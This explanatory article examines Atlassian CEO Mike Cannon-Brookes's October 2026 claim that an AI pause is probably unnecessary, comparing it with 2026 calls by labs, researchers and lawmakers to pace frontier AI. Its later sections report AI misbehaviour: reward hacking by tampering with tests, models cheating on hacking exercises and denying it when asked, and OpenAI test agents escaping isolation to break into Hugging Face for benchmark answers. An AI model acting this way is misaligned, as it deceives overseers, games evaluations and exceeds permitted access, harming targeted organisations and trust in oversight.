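# Atlassian CEO Mike Cannon-Brookes on why an AI pause is probably unnecessary

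## What did Mike Cannon-Brookes say about pausing AI?

Mike Cannon-Brookes is the chief executive of Atlassian, an Australian company that sells software for organising work. He founded it with Scott Farquhar in 2002. Their first product was Jira, a tool for tracking projects and their problems, followed by Confluence, where teams write and share documents, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Atlassian CEO Mike Cannon-Brookes About Atlassian and AI*. Atlassian's main AI product, Rovo, began as an assistant, and in May 2026 the company presented a version that can plan and carry out multi-step work by itself (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

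In October 2026, at Atlassian's Team '26 Europe conference in Amsterdam, Cannon-Brookes told journalists that his company would not slow down and could not control the pace of AI development. Moore's (2026) TechRadar report, *‘It's out of our hands anyway’*, also reports that he said there is probably no need to pause AI development. A few weeks earlier, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had backed a slowdown. iTnews' *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* covered the Anthropic CEO's appeal in September.

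### His words and the reporters' words

Moore's report appeared at 10:00 UTC on Saturday, October 10, and The News International's *Atlassian's CEO says AI can't be paused* (2026) followed 56 minutes later. The two reports contain four short quotations from Cannon-Brookes, and everything else attributed to him on this subject is paraphrase.

| Wording | Whose words | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
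| "It's out of our hands anyway" | Cannon-Brookes | Moore, headline |
| "There's nothing that we can do" | Cannon-Brookes | Moore, line under the headline |
| "Will we slow down? No, we won't" | Cannon-Brookes | The News International |
| "We cannot control that" | Cannon-Brookes | The News International |
| There probably isn't a need to pause AI development | Paraphrase | Moore, headline |
| AI can't be paused | Paraphrase | The News International, headline |
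| Countries are competing, so development will go on whatever one firm does | Paraphrase | The News International |
| He may be too pragmatic | Paraphrase | The News International |
| The rewards are gains in efficiency and productivity | Paraphrase | The News International |

The remark that a pause is probably unnecessary is the most contentious item on this list and the least well sourced. It appears in the headline outside the quotation marks, and none of the four quotations contains the word "pause", so readers can't tell exactly what he said. He may have said flatly that a pause is unnecessary, or that he doubted one would help, or something vaguer that an editor tightened. The word "probably" could be his or the headline writer's.

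The News International article most likely retells Moore's report. It was published within the hour, covers the same briefing, and shows no sign of a separate interview. It adds useful detail but shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Moore's headline is about whether a pause is needed, while The News International's is about whether one is possible. Someone who read only one of them would get a different impression of Cannon-Brookes's opinion than someone who read only the other.

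### The reasons he gave

Cannon-Brookes's reasoning is available only in The News International's paraphrase. He argued that countries are competing to lead in AI, so development will continue quickly regardless of what any one firm does. "We cannot control that," he said, and Atlassian therefore has to deal with the situation as it is. He conceded that he might be too pragmatic, but repeated that the matter was out of his control. He then discussed the benefits, mainly efficiency and productivity.

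Cannon-Brookes seems to anticipate an objection only when he concedes that he may be too pragmatic. The objection is presumably that he treats as fixed something people could still change. It is easy to read too much into this concession, which falls short of saying that a pause might be necessary and is only reported second-hand.

He had praised AI's effect on productivity before. In an earlier interview quoted in The Nightly's *Atlassian CEO Mike Cannon-Brookes says he’s sticking around after long-serving president quits*, he called AI coding tools "super productive", said Atlassian saw this internally, and predicted far more software developers in five years. In March 2026 he cut about 1,600 jobs, roughly a tenth of the staff, partly to pay for more investment in AI, as Atlassian (2026) told employees. He has a financial interest in the gains he describes, so he is not a neutral observer,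 though he may still be right about them.

Cannon-Brookes did talk that month about how AI could go wrong in the workplace. According to The News International, he named trust as the main issue and proposed that AI systems work inside Atlassian's software, where customers can track what they do. *‘The accountability is with Mike’* (Ang, 2026) reported his view that the hardest part of putting such systems to work is the interface and the accountability, not the model. His example was an employee who has AI build a chart from several documents and must then take care not to leak them. These are real problems about who may see and do what in an office, and a software company can fix many of them. The reported remarks don't address the separate question of whether the next generation of models will be dangerous in itself.

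### Labs, deployers and what a pause would stop

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier labs* are the companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A *deployer* builds products on AI models, mostly ones that other companies have trained.

Atlassian mainly deploys AI models, as Cannon-Brookes explained on the investor Harry Stebbings's podcast 20VC, in an interview recorded in Amsterdam and released on October 12. *Atlassian does not use Chinese AI models in production, its CEO says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company uses Nvidia's Nemotron models, models from the French company Mistral and others, and sees its job as picking the best model for each task as cheaply as possible. Some of the models it uses are *open-weight*, which means anyone can download and run their trained parameters (the numbers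 that determine how a model behaves). Atlassian also fine-tunes open models, training them a little further for a particular job, but Cannon-Brookes said it doesn't call the results its own.

He was sceptical of going further with specialised models. He argued that a specialised model would have to keep beating the latest general models on price and performance, and that few do. If he is right, much of the improvement in Atlassian's products has to come from the companies that train general models, so a slowdown at those suppliers would affect Atlassian whatever it decided about its own pace.

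An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Rovo is now one. *Atlassian lays groundwork for humans and AI agents* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Rovo can work for hours, but the user sets the objective, reviews the plan, corrects it along the way and checks the result. When a product manager asked for a short video for Instagram, Rovo looked up how to make one, worked out what the format required and obtained tools for generating video. Atlassian told customers in a product update that companies can also assign work in Jira to coding agents from other suppliers and keep a record of what each agent did.

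A *pause* is a halt to training or releasing more capable models, for a set time or until some condition is met. *Pacing*, or a slowdown, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Under either one, Rovo could keep running on today's models, and Atlassian could keep adding features to it.

Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, going by iTnews' headline. Cannon-Brookes' statement that "there probably isn't a need to pause" would not contradict that, since someone can think a complete halt unnecessary and still want the labs to go more slowly. His remark "Will we slow down? No, we won't" sounds closer to a direct reply, but "we" seems to mean Atlassian and its own software development. The News International took it that way, reporting that the firm had no plans to alter its development process.

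### Three claims

Put together, the quotations and paraphrases contain three claims, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the others:

1. **No need:** a pause in AI development is probably unnecessary.

2. **No control:** the matter is out of "our" hands.

3. **No slowing:** Atlassian will not slow down.

Whether a pause is needed depends on how the dangers of faster AI development compare with its benefits. The only relevant reason reported for Cannon-Brookes's view is productivity, which addresses only the benefits. To conclude that a pause is unnecessary, he would also have to argue that the dangers are small, remote, or manageable without one. He may have done so in the room, but the reported reasoning doesn't include such an argument. Someone who thought the dangers were grave could accept all his reported points about efficiency and still favor a pause.

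The claim about control rests on competition between countries. It doesn't support the claim about need, because AI development could be both dangerous and unstoppable. The word "anyway" in "It's out of our hands anyway" suggests that Cannon-Brookes was offering the point about control as a fallback. Even if he is wrong about the need, nobody he is speaking for could act on it. That is a good form of argument, but its strength here depends on who "our" refers to.

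"No slowing" is a different kind of claim because it is a statement of intent from the man who runs the company. It is a direct quotation, and there is little to dispute in it as a forecast. The claim about control also makes it look reasonable. If Atlassian slowing down would not affect how fast AI advances, the company would give up the gains without benefiting anyone. But we can infer very little from the statement about whether frontier labs should pause, because a deployer can ship new features at full speed while the labs train no new models.

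### Whose hands?

"Our hands" could be Atlassian's, the software industry's or everyone's.

If he was talking about Atlassian, he was saying that one deployer cannot stop or slow the development of frontier models. Most of the surrounding paraphrase fits this reading: development continues regardless of what "one firm" does, Atlassian must deal with reality, and the matter is not in "his" control. The claim is modest and very likely true, since a company that builds mostly on other people's models has no frontier training run to halt. But someone could agree with it and still support a pause. Supporters want the labs or governments to act, and Atlassian's inability to slow development is not evidence that labs and governments are also unable to.

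He may instead have meant the software industry, including all the companies that buy AI models and build on them. The claim would then be that these companies have no say over the pace even if they act together. This is harder to assess, and something he said in the 20VC interview complicates it. Stanciuc reported that Atlassian runs no Chinese models in production because some customers object to them and Atlassian follows its customers. So buyers do have some influence over which models a deployer uses. But choosing between models is a much smaller thing than changing how fast labs train new ones, and Cannon-Brookes doubted that even this resistance would last once the models companies were refusing became cheaper and better. If "the industry" also includes the frontier labs, the claim is much bolder. It would mean that companies whose own chief executives had just backed a slowdown could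 not bring one about.

On the widest reading of his claim, no company, government or group of governments can slow AI. Only this reading would make a pause impossible, so only this one supports The News International's headline. It also best fits the reason he gave, because competition between countries is an obstacle for governments and not just for Atlassian. But that competition doesn't prove that nobody can slow AI. Competing countries are still making choices, and rivals have an interest in some agreements as well as in winning. He would also need to show that no government could be confident enough of its rivals' restraint to hold back too, and that no agreement between them could change this. He doesn't argue this in either report.

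## What were the warnings, and what did they ask for?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose the pause if the labs didn't agree to it quickly. Elon Musk signed the letter, but the labs carried on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the idea made little sense at the time. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive, so studying them for dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

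### June and July: asking for the means

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated way to pause. It was worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, so that progress speeds itself up. The company said its Claude models already wrote the large majority of new code in its codebase. It argued that the world had no tools to control the pace if this acceleration kept compounding, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

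Staff at ControlAI, a campaign group, responded with a post titled "Anthropic did not call for a pause". This was a fair point, since Anthropic wanted a pause to be possible but did not ask anyone to begin one. A few hours later Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Alex Amadori, also of ControlAI, objected that it did not address catastrophic risks. He argued that surviving superintelligent AI would require worldwide limits on developing powerful systems, not just on deploying them.

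"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, made a similar request to the US government. It says the labs themselves believe they may be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, development could advance faster than anyone can understand or control the results, so society may need the option to gain time. But competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow all frontier development at once. The signatories therefore asked the government to back international work on the technical and political tools that a deliberate slowdown would require. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprinted the text as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that they were asking the government to prepare and were not yet asking for a change of pace.

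The statement launched with 1,134 signatures, all from people at companies that build frontier models, as SiliconANGLE reported in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Of these, 267 were anonymous, according to the copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. A day later the total had passed 1,200. According to a count in thezvi's post, 546 signatories were from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, including DeepMind. That was 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their staff, based on rough headcounts from LinkedIn.

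Most employees had not signed, but many of the most senior ones had. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI did so cautiously, saying that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

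Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". He said they wanted the option of slowing down at some point, with support from a third party.

The wording was loose enough for people with different views on a slowdown to sign. Most of the signatories' comments fit his description, but some don't. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, only that failing to plan for one would be negligent. A colleague of his was "not in favor of stopping". But Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, wrote that the world was in a deadly race and that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Micah Carroll, another OpenAI signatory, thought people might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

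That looseness annoyed Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. He called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but said it was still soft-pedalling. He argued that if engineers disagreed about a bridge the way AI experts disagree about catastrophe, the authorities would close the bridge at once. thezvi agreed with the direction of this criticism but defended the vagueness, arguing that a blunter statement would have lost many signatories.

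### September: asking for a slower pace

By early September some people were asking for more than preparation. On September 4 the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked the labs to work together until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. *Alignment* is the work of making a model's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend, and *misalignment* is a departure from those intentions.

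OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a similar warning two days later. He wrote in a blog post, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He favoured both voluntary steps by the labs and binding rules that might slow them all down.

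On September 7 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was resigning. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that people at OpenAI didn't understand how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff did understand the risks but had locked themselves into a race because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly as they would.

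Two of Anthropic's safety researchers publicly backed parts of what he said, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more worried.

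Coxon asked other lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to call for different conditions. A month later, Cannon-Brookes gave much the same reason for carrying on. But the researchers Coxon addressed train frontier models, so they can withdraw their work from a training run, which nobody at Atlassian can do.

### Amodei's essay

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on Saturday, September 12. Its central demand is that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models, though he adds that progress would still seem fast. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. He does not mean halting training or technical progress.

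Amodei says two things changed his mind. One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

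In the essay, Amodei also addresses the objection that labs might waste the time a slowdown gave them, which he says was always his question about the 2023 proposal. He argues that because current models can act as agents, deceive and cheat, researchers can now study those failures directly and learn how to prevent them. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided the labs spent it on alignment. A lab that slowed its releases but kept its best researchers on capabilities would gain little safety from the delay.

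The plan has three steps, which Amodei says need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models.

2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments support them where the law stands in the way.

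3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

Amodei suggests METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, as one possible evaluator. He compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Ball (2026) quotes him in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* as admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The embedded evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they could also publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

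In the essay, Amodei asks governments to require other frontier labs to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. He also asks them to help with forms of coordination that are legally difficult for the labs, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves. According to the legal site Lawfare, a lab that pauses on its own runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement that a court could object to. With authoritarian states, Amodei would start with agreements that suit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

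Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators, with immediate effect, but to nothing else on the list. This is a real commitment, and would be awkward for a company with something to hide, but Anthropic was promising to accept scrutiny and could have kept that promise in full without slowing down. The limits on speed depend on other labs and on governments. Amodei's defence would be that the evaluators have to come first, because he sees them as the key to verifying any later promise to go slower. That is reasonable, but it means he said "we must slow" without yet having bound his own company to a slower pace.

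In November, after Cannon-Brookes had spoken, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and proposed legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic was already using a 14-day version of that limit internally, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0*.

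### Who agreed, and to what

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the September essay the same day. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. He had already said in late July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also told employees in September that OpenAI was considering slowing its development, but his public promise, like Amodei's, was about access for evaluators.

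Musk replied "Dario is right" and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as people across the board, is a greater danger to mankind than nuclear weapons, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. He agreed about the danger, but in Gibson's account his reply didn't commit xAI to evaluators, a slower pace or anything else.

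Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed with Amodei. The most prominent dissenter was Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia and had spoken against a slowdown two days before the essay appeared.

European executives joined the discussion on September 25, at a forum for chief executives in London. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland, northern Europe and Israel, said that slowing the technology was important but would need regulation and enforcement across countries to work. Samer Abu-Ltaif, Microsoft's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said responsible innovation requires regulation and wanted governments to coordinate their rules. Forsdick (2026), in *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’*, counts both among the leaders supporting a slowdown.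 White belongs there, but Abu-Ltaif's quoted remarks are about guardrails and consistent rules, which a company could welcome without wanting anyone to go slower.

### A pause now, or the means to slow later

These calls differ most in whether they wanted anyone to slow down straight away.

| Call | Slow down at once? | Who was to act | Condition or end point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Yes, halt training above GPT-4's level | All labs, or else governments | At least six months |
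| Anthropic, June 4, 2026 | No, make a pause possible | Developers together, not one alone | If the acceleration kept compounding |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 28 | No, build the tools first | US government, within an international effort | If society needs to buy time |
| State lawmakers, September 4 | Yes, pace development | All frontier labs together | Until safety overtakes capability |
| Pachocki, September 6 | Soon | Labs voluntarily, and rule-makers | While alignment and monitoring fall short |
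| Amodei, September 12 | Yes, pace development without halting it | Labs, outside evaluators and governments | Time to align models, with outside confirmation |
| White, September 25 | Yes, if rules are enforced | Governments | Enforcement across countries |

Only the 2023 letter asked for an immediate halt. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another letter, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The lab leaders of 2026 were not asking for such a ban. In his November essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great.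 He said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In December he said he would support a pause only if it was a verifiable global freeze that included China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

Cannon-Brookes reportedly said that a pause is probably unnecessary, but the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had not proposed one that autumn. Any disagreement between him and Amodei would be over pacing.

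Cannon-Brookes is also closer to the July statement than he might seem. Its signatories agreed that no company could slow frontier AI development alone and that the world lacked the tools to do it together, so they concluded that somebody should build those tools. Cannon-Brookes started from a similar description and concluded that Atlassian should carry on with its work. The signatories gave the lack of tools as their reason for asking, so to show that they were wrong, he would need to argue that nobody can build the tools or that building them isn't worthwhile.

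A request for the means to slow down later has its own weaknesses. It is easy to support because the signatories don't have to delay anything now, and it leaves open who will decide when to slow down. Supporters also read more into the statement than it contains. The employees had asked only for tools, but when the US congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the statement in August, he called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

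But some of the preparation is hard and can't be rushed. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a system in which the government would cap the risk a company may run, for instance at less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. Auditors would have to work out when a company's AI systems were doing AI research, and the project concedes that the scheme needs more preparation and might be hard to run competently. A government that started only in an emergency would probably have to use something cruder.

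### Was anyone asking Atlassian?

None of these calls asked deployers to slow down. The 2023 letter concerned the training of the largest models. The July statement, signed only by people who worked at frontier labs, addressed the US government about automated AI development. Amodei addressed "every frontier AI company" and then governments. The state lawmakers wrote to the labs, and Coxon appealed to the labs' researchers. Even Amadori, who wanted much stricter limits than Anthropic did, wanted to limit development, not deployment.

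So when Cannon-Brookes said "Will we slow down? No, we won't," he was refusing a request that nobody in this series had made of a company like his. A journalist in Amsterdam may well have asked him the question, in which case he could hardly have avoided answering. But his answer is compatible with everything Amodei proposed.

Daniel Hulme, chief AI officer at the advertising group WPP, is a closer match for Cannon-Brookes. Two weeks before Cannon-Brookes spoke, Hulme told Forsdick and a colleague that getting every company and country to agree on a pause was not realistic, and that he didn't expect a slowdown. Like Cannon-Brookes, he was commenting on a decision that other companies would have to make. His remark is a forecast and doesn't address whether they should agree to a pause. If enough executives repeat such a forecast, they can help make it true.

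### The charge of self-interest

Critics of the September calls said the labs were acting in their own interest. Part of the charge is *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they protect it from competitors. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, said he could clearly see the "self-interest" of leading companies that asked everyone else to slow down. Mistral, a French lab that supplies models to Atlassian, has its own interest as a smaller competitor. It accused the American companies of using fear to "consolidate their market position" and of pushing for rules that would disadvantage smaller competitors.

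The timing also looked convenient, because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares, and a warning that a product may be too powerful to control is also, in a way, an advertisement for it. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June and was reportedly aiming to list in mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. OpenAI's valuation was reportedly expected to exceed $1 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and had been boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

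Amodei expected this. He wrote in his September essay that Anthropic has long advocated regulation, even when this brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" or capture. In November he added that the company had many times given up revenue, or substantial parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. Both statements are a chief executive's account of his own company, so they shouldn't carry much weight alone.

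The behaviour of people with less to gain is better evidence. The state lawmakers had no lab to promote. Coxon gave up his job and attacked his former employers by name. Hubinger said in public that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, a poor marketing message weeks before a share sale. The July signatories came from companies that compete fiercely, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement across so many "bitter rivalries" was a warning worth attention. Lab employees often own shares in their companies, so the signatories are not disinterested. But if the warnings were marketing, it is hard to see why hundreds of employees at rival firms, many of them anonymous, asked the government for tools that could hold back their own products.

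The charge is stronger against the design of a slowdown than against the warnings themselves. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He means this as reassurance, but to Lescure or Mistral it is exactly the problem, because a slowdown that preserves everyone's relative position benefits whoever is ahead. Rules could reduce that advantage, for example by applying only to the most capable models and letting smaller labs catch up to a set level. But Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to catch up, so he could accept such a rule only for some of those who are behind.

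None of this shows that the danger is small, since a company can profit from a true warning. Karpf, the harshest of these critics, doesn't dispute the need for restraint. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, and regards a handful of unencumbered companies competing for customers and investors as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He objects to letting the industry police itself. He also rejects the premise that Cannon-Brookes relies on: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," he writes, because regulation changes what companies find it profitable to build.

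## How strong is the case that AI needs to slow down?

The case for slowing AI development has three premises:

1. Capabilities are growing faster than developers' means of making them safe.
2. The gap could cause severe harm.
3. More time would narrow the gap.

Anyone who rejects one of these can agree with Cannon-Brookes that a pause is probably unnecessary. Accepting all three doesn't quite settle whether a pause is needed, because delay has downsides too, and slowing development might be enough.

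Most of the evidence dates from the second half of 2026. By the time Cannon-Brookes spoke in October, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The most detailed measurement of how fast AI is improving came out in November, and a broad comparison of how often AI agents cheat in December. He couldn't have known about either, but both are relevant to whether he was right.

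### Why recursive self-improvement and misalignment are worse together

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which a lab's researchers use AI to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods, and the better model that results helps with the next round. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to build a new generation, and each generation doubles the speed of work on the one after. The next three generations take six months, three months and six weeks, so the lab builds four generations in under two years instead of four years.

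Real research wouldn't speed up so neatly. Large training runs take time on a limited number of chips, and researchers have to wait for experimental results. If AI can't speed up a quarter of the work, even doing the rest instantly would make the whole process only four times as fast. How far the loop can go depends on which steps still slow it down, and outsiders know little about that.

Misalignment arises because developers don't write a model's goals into it directly. They train it partly by rewarding results that score well, and it can learn to get the score in ways they didn't want. In one form of this, called *reward hacking*, an AI agent asked to fix a program might instead tamper with the tests so that the program appears to pass. Nolan points out that such flaws may not show up until a system has more autonomy or capability.

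If a misaligned model does much of the work of building its successor, it may pass on its flaws, and people have less time to find them before the next model arrives. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, told Nolan that it would be "insane" to pursue recursive self-improvement and fully hand over the controls to a system that wasn't clearly aligned.

### How fast are capabilities growing?

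The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

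METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that this number has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

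The estimate of 1.9 depends heavily on the method. METR's alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.9 figure may be higher than 1.4 because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

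The cause of the acceleration matters more to the argument than its exact size. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) didn't explain it. METR tentatively guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR understood that AI couldn't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, so people were still needed. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

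The public has to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR said the redactions removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but it is a problem for outsiders, because the evidence that AI is speeding up research may also show how to do it. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic before or during the project, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work.

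Cannon-Brookes had weaker evidence available. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less sure in private, since the unpublished version had a central estimate just below two and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR later judged that the public version understated the acceleration. In October, a reader relying on Anthropic's public statement would have been somewhat reassured.

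There was also a reasonable case for doubting that AI was accelerating at all. METR has long tested models on tasks of varying difficulty, and earlier in the year Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which made it difficult to tell how much better it was than its predecessors. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. It added that benchmarks favour self-contained, easily checked tasks, unlike much human work. METR's November study is better evidence because it used internal data and examined possible causes, but the objection about the kinds of tasks in benchmarks still applies. Models are also close to the top score on more and more of the study's benchmarks.

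Results outside Anthropic suggest that the growth is real, at least in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, asks models to attack a simulated corporate network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a November model, completed all 12 tests on the hardest version of the network. GPT-5.6 Sol, a July model, failed all 12.

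### Is safety keeping up?

Capabilities and safety have no common unit, so nobody can measure the gap between them. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, which would at least have compared the effort going into each. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic says publicly that safety work needs time to catch up, so that split is one of the more useful numbers it could have let an outsider verify.

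The remaining evidence is that current methods of making models safe have serious flaws. In July the UK institute tested five frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises with set rules. All five sometimes broke the rules, and most didn't admit it when the testers asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety assessment report"), by the Chinese technology writer 茄子 (2026), reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't catch every case either. The institute warned against treating the cheating as proof of a human-like intention to deceive, and thought it depended heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable the model is.

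In December, after Cannon-Brookes had spoken, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Anthropic had also said that it gets harder to improve its own monitoring and reduce reward hacking as models advance.

These are signs of strain, but they don't prove that safety is falling behind overall. Some safety measures have improved quickly, including several that Anthropic introduced after its models caused trouble that summer. The first premise is well supported on how fast capabilities are growing, but less so on whether safety is keeping up.

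### The break-ins of 2026

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share, disclosed in mid-July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The system gained access to some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

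The agents belonged to OpenAI, which confirmed on July 21 that it had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark of hacking skill (OpenAI, 2026). It had run the models without the safeguards that normally block such activity, to measure the most they could do. The agents were working in a closed test environment, but they found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to take them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

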